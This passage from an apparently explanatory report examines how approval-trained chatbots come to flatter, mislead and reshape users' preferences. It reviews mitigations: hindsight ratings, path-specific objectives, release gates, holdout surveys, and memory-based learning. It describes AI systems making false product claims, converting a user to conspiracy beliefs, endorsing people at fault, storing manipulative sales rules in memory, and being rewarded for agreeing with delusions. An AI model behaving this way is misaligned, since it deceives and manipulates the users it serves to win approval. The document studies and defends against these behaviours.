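A developer can also wait to ask for a rating until the user knows how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates this delay. A language model plays a shopper who talks to a chatbot, decides what to buy, and judges the conversation only after seeing a simulated outcome.

They tested the result on 200 people, who shopped for products whose features only the chatbot could see. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

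| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings are slightly higher for the chatbot that served people worse. Hindsight ratings are higher for the other chatbot, by a much larger margin. Given the spread of the answers, detecting the difference would take about 6,200 immediate ratings of each chatbot, but about 25 hindsight ratings of each are enough.

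Simulated outcomes help because they don't depend on what the chatbot claimed. If the chatbot says a television has 8K resolution and the simulation shows that it doesn't, the false claim earns no reward. A mistaken simulation can teach the chatbot errors, but it creates no incentive to mislead users.

Product features are easy to check, though. For the restaurant, a company would have to wait two years or trust a simulation of the local restaurant trade. Participants who bought nothing also received no further information, so their ratings wouldn't penalize a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase. The study also assigned participants their requirements. If a chatbot had persuaded someone that they needed 8K, they might be just as pleased in hindsight.

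### Ignoring gains from a changed user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a method meant to remove the reward for changing what people want. The method calculates each action's reward as if the user's preferences had developed along some default path, regardless of how the action actually affects them.

They illustrate it with an agent hurrying to an ice-cream cone while a person blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to take it. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route. The objective removes the agent's incentive to push the person in, but doesn't make it try to keep them out of the river.

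In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, this slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. The drift didn't stop, because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see, and even random recommendations shifted their preferences a little.

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, suppose a user's affinity is 0.5 for one item and 0.1 for another. A system that earns no credit for changing her will recommend the first item, which she already prefers. With a step size of 0.1, ten recommendations still raise her affinity for it to 0.83. The objective removes the part of the approval gap that comes from changing users, but users still change when the system recommends what they like.

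It also requires an estimate of how each user would have changed anyway, as does the shift penalty that researchers tested in simulation. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so a developer has to rely on a simulation or a simple assumption, such as that the user wouldn't have changed.

### Which version of the user should judge

When a system has changed the person rating it, it is unclear whether that version of the person should have the final say. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits unwanted influence or forbids too much.

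In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects to the first and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates every later one +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him yields a total of zero after two steps and a positive total from the third.

| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Later approval can outweigh the original objection, as with Bob |
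| The user's at the end | Earlier objections don't count at all |
| The user's at the start | The system resists later changes of mind, and can still push people into lives they come to dislike |
| That of the person the user would have become without the system | The system gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and some unwanted influence remains |
| The user's at each moment, with any change from that natural course forbidden | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
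| The user's at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan useful long-term help |
| That of one version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing its aims can still change the person |
| Every possible version's, all of which must prefer the system to its absence | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Judging a system by its user's starting preferences is less safe than it looks. Carroll and colleagues show this with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet and continues to do so after he has come to hate it.

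Standard RLHF comes closest to letting the user judge at the end. Ratings in hindsight do the same, but with better information about the outcome. The path-specific objective resembles judging by the person the user would have become. Better data would not settle which standard is right, because Carroll and colleagues can make the influence in Bob's example seem welcome by changing the story while keeping every number the same. Instead of falling for a conspiracy theory, he might come to love a kind of music he used to avoid.

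Carroll and colleagues use tiny, purpose-built examples, which show that each standard can fail but not how often it would. They also point out that people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A developer might likewise rule out the clearest abuses without such a theory, but would have to justify those choices by something other than ratings.

### Tests before release

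Vetoes and added safety data change the model's training data, and they only partly worked in Williams and colleagues' simulations. A release gate instead tests the finished update and keeps a bad one from reaching users. It does not change the approval gap, so the next round of training will push the model in the same direction.

Sample size is hardly a constraint, since the developer can generate as many replies as it wants. Detecting a rise in wrongful endorsement from 34% to 37% takes about 4,000 replies from each version. Choosing the right prompts is harder. Zhang and colleagues' trained models endorsed people at fault 6 to 25 points more often, but most of their scores on a standard sycophancy test moved by no more than about four points. A measure of validation also failed to detect the change, because it counted warm replies even when they told people they were at fault.

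A better gate separates cases where agreement is warranted from cases where it isn't, and includes users who ask for honesty. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 such prompts, labeled by whether the claim deserves correction, how much is at stake and how open the user seems to disagreement. Their automated grader matched human verdicts about 92% of the time. Given the effect of user profiles, a developer should run the tests both with and without them.

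The gate should also compare each update with a fixed older version, because small rises can add up, as they did with GPT-4o. If the limit is three points and each update adds two, every update passes when compared with the one before it, but the second fails against the fixed version because the total rise is four points.

### Surveying a holdout group

A gate tests what the model writes, but finding out whether users' beliefs have changed means asking them. A company can leave a randomly chosen group, the holdout, on an older model and survey it alongside users of the new one. If the difference is measured in standard deviations, the usual formula becomes

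people per group = 7.84 × 2 / difference²

Detecting a belief shift of 0.05 standard deviations, less than half the shift in opinions that Gauthier and colleagues found on X, takes about 6,300 people per group. By the earlier rough estimate for ChatGPT, the optimizer gets enough ratings for both groups in about four minutes, at no extra cost. The monitor has to survey users about their beliefs. If one in ten answers, it needs to invite about 125,000 people, and those who answer may not be typical.

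Asking the same people before and after reduces the number of people needed. If their two answers have a correlation of 0.8, about 2,300 people per group are enough.

Keeping the holdout on the same old version for several cycles also helps. Suppose each update shifts beliefs by 0.01 standard deviations. Comparing one version with the next would take about 157,000 people per group. After five updates, the difference from the holdout would be 0.05, which takes far fewer people to detect. The drawback is that people in the holdout miss every improvement in the meantime. The old model also influences users, so this comparison doesn't match Carroll and colleagues' baseline, in which the system does nothing.

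A large effect on a few people can barely change the average. If an update shifts the beliefs of a susceptible 2% of users by half a standard deviation, the overall average moves by only 0.01 standard deviations, which again takes about 157,000 people per group to detect. Surveying only the susceptible users would take 63 per group. A company that hides users' traits from the reward model therefore has good reason to let its monitoring team see those traits.

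Surveys also take days or weeks, so a company that retrains every five hours would have to release updates less often or accept getting the results after they ship.

### Learning without retraining

Slowing a system's learning also has drawbacks. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed system should keep learning as long as it has room to improve and receives a reward, because its environment changes, its owners' goals change, and it meets situations that no training set contained. Their examples include Lyft, whose system for matching drivers with passengers learns from each result. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, which brought in more than $30 million in extra annual revenue.

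A completed ride is a much better reward than a thumbs-up because both parties can check it. Behdin and colleagues also say that a recommender changes its users' preferences by repeatedly suggesting the same content, which they count as a reason to keep learning. It is equally a reason for caution about steering, because new ratings can confirm tastes that the system created.

A system can also learn without changing its weights, by writing down lessons and looking them up later. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this on simulated customer service for a bank, using a memory system that their company makes. After each conversation, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, and wrote a rule for next time. Its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory, or 2.6 times if it also received the correct solution after a failure.

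The verdicts in that test were always correct and judged whether the agent had done the job. If the agent learned from thumbs-up ratings instead, it might write a rule in memory to mention the friendship when a customer hesitates to invest. That rule could take effect in the next conversation, without an update cycle. Tablan and colleagues count it as an advantage that memory avoids the new safety evaluation each weight update needs, but skipping that evaluation also removes the release gate that would catch the rule.

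If a memory drew rules from single ratings, the rules would mostly be noise. If users approve of flattery 82% of the time and frankness 80% of the time, and we compare one rating of each, flattery gets the thumbs-up in only 53% of the pairs where the ratings differ. A memory would have to pool thousands of ratings to learn such a small difference reliably, as a reward model does.

Memory has one advantage in that people can read it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, rewarded a system for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI and for answering sceptical users sensibly. One language model improved another's written instructions using its conversations and rewards. The instructions usually stated the strategy, and deleting those passages reduced the behaviour while keeping much of the useful learning. Across three tasks, reinforcement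 learning on the weights needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as rewriting the instructions, although on two of them it reached a higher reward than any set of instructions.

In most of these runs, the language model was explicitly told to look for exploits because it otherwise tended not to suggest them. The instructions may also leave out things the model already does, so reading them won't reveal flattery that was there from the start.

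Storing lessons in memory therefore mostly moves the problem from the weights to the memory. A harmful rule in memory is easier to find and delete than a change spread over billions of weights, but it can take effect sooner, and restoring an older model doesn't remove it. In Tablan and colleagues' test, two different models each did better with the other's memory, so a rule for winning approval could also keep working after the model that wrote it is replaced.

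Lessons stored as text may not stay separate from the weights either. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had models write lessons from two simple text games, then trained the models to behave as if the lessons were in their prompt. The models improved over successive rounds and no longer needed the text. A company that did this with lessons from its users could inspect each batch before training on it, but after training, deleting a lesson from the memory would not remove it from the model.
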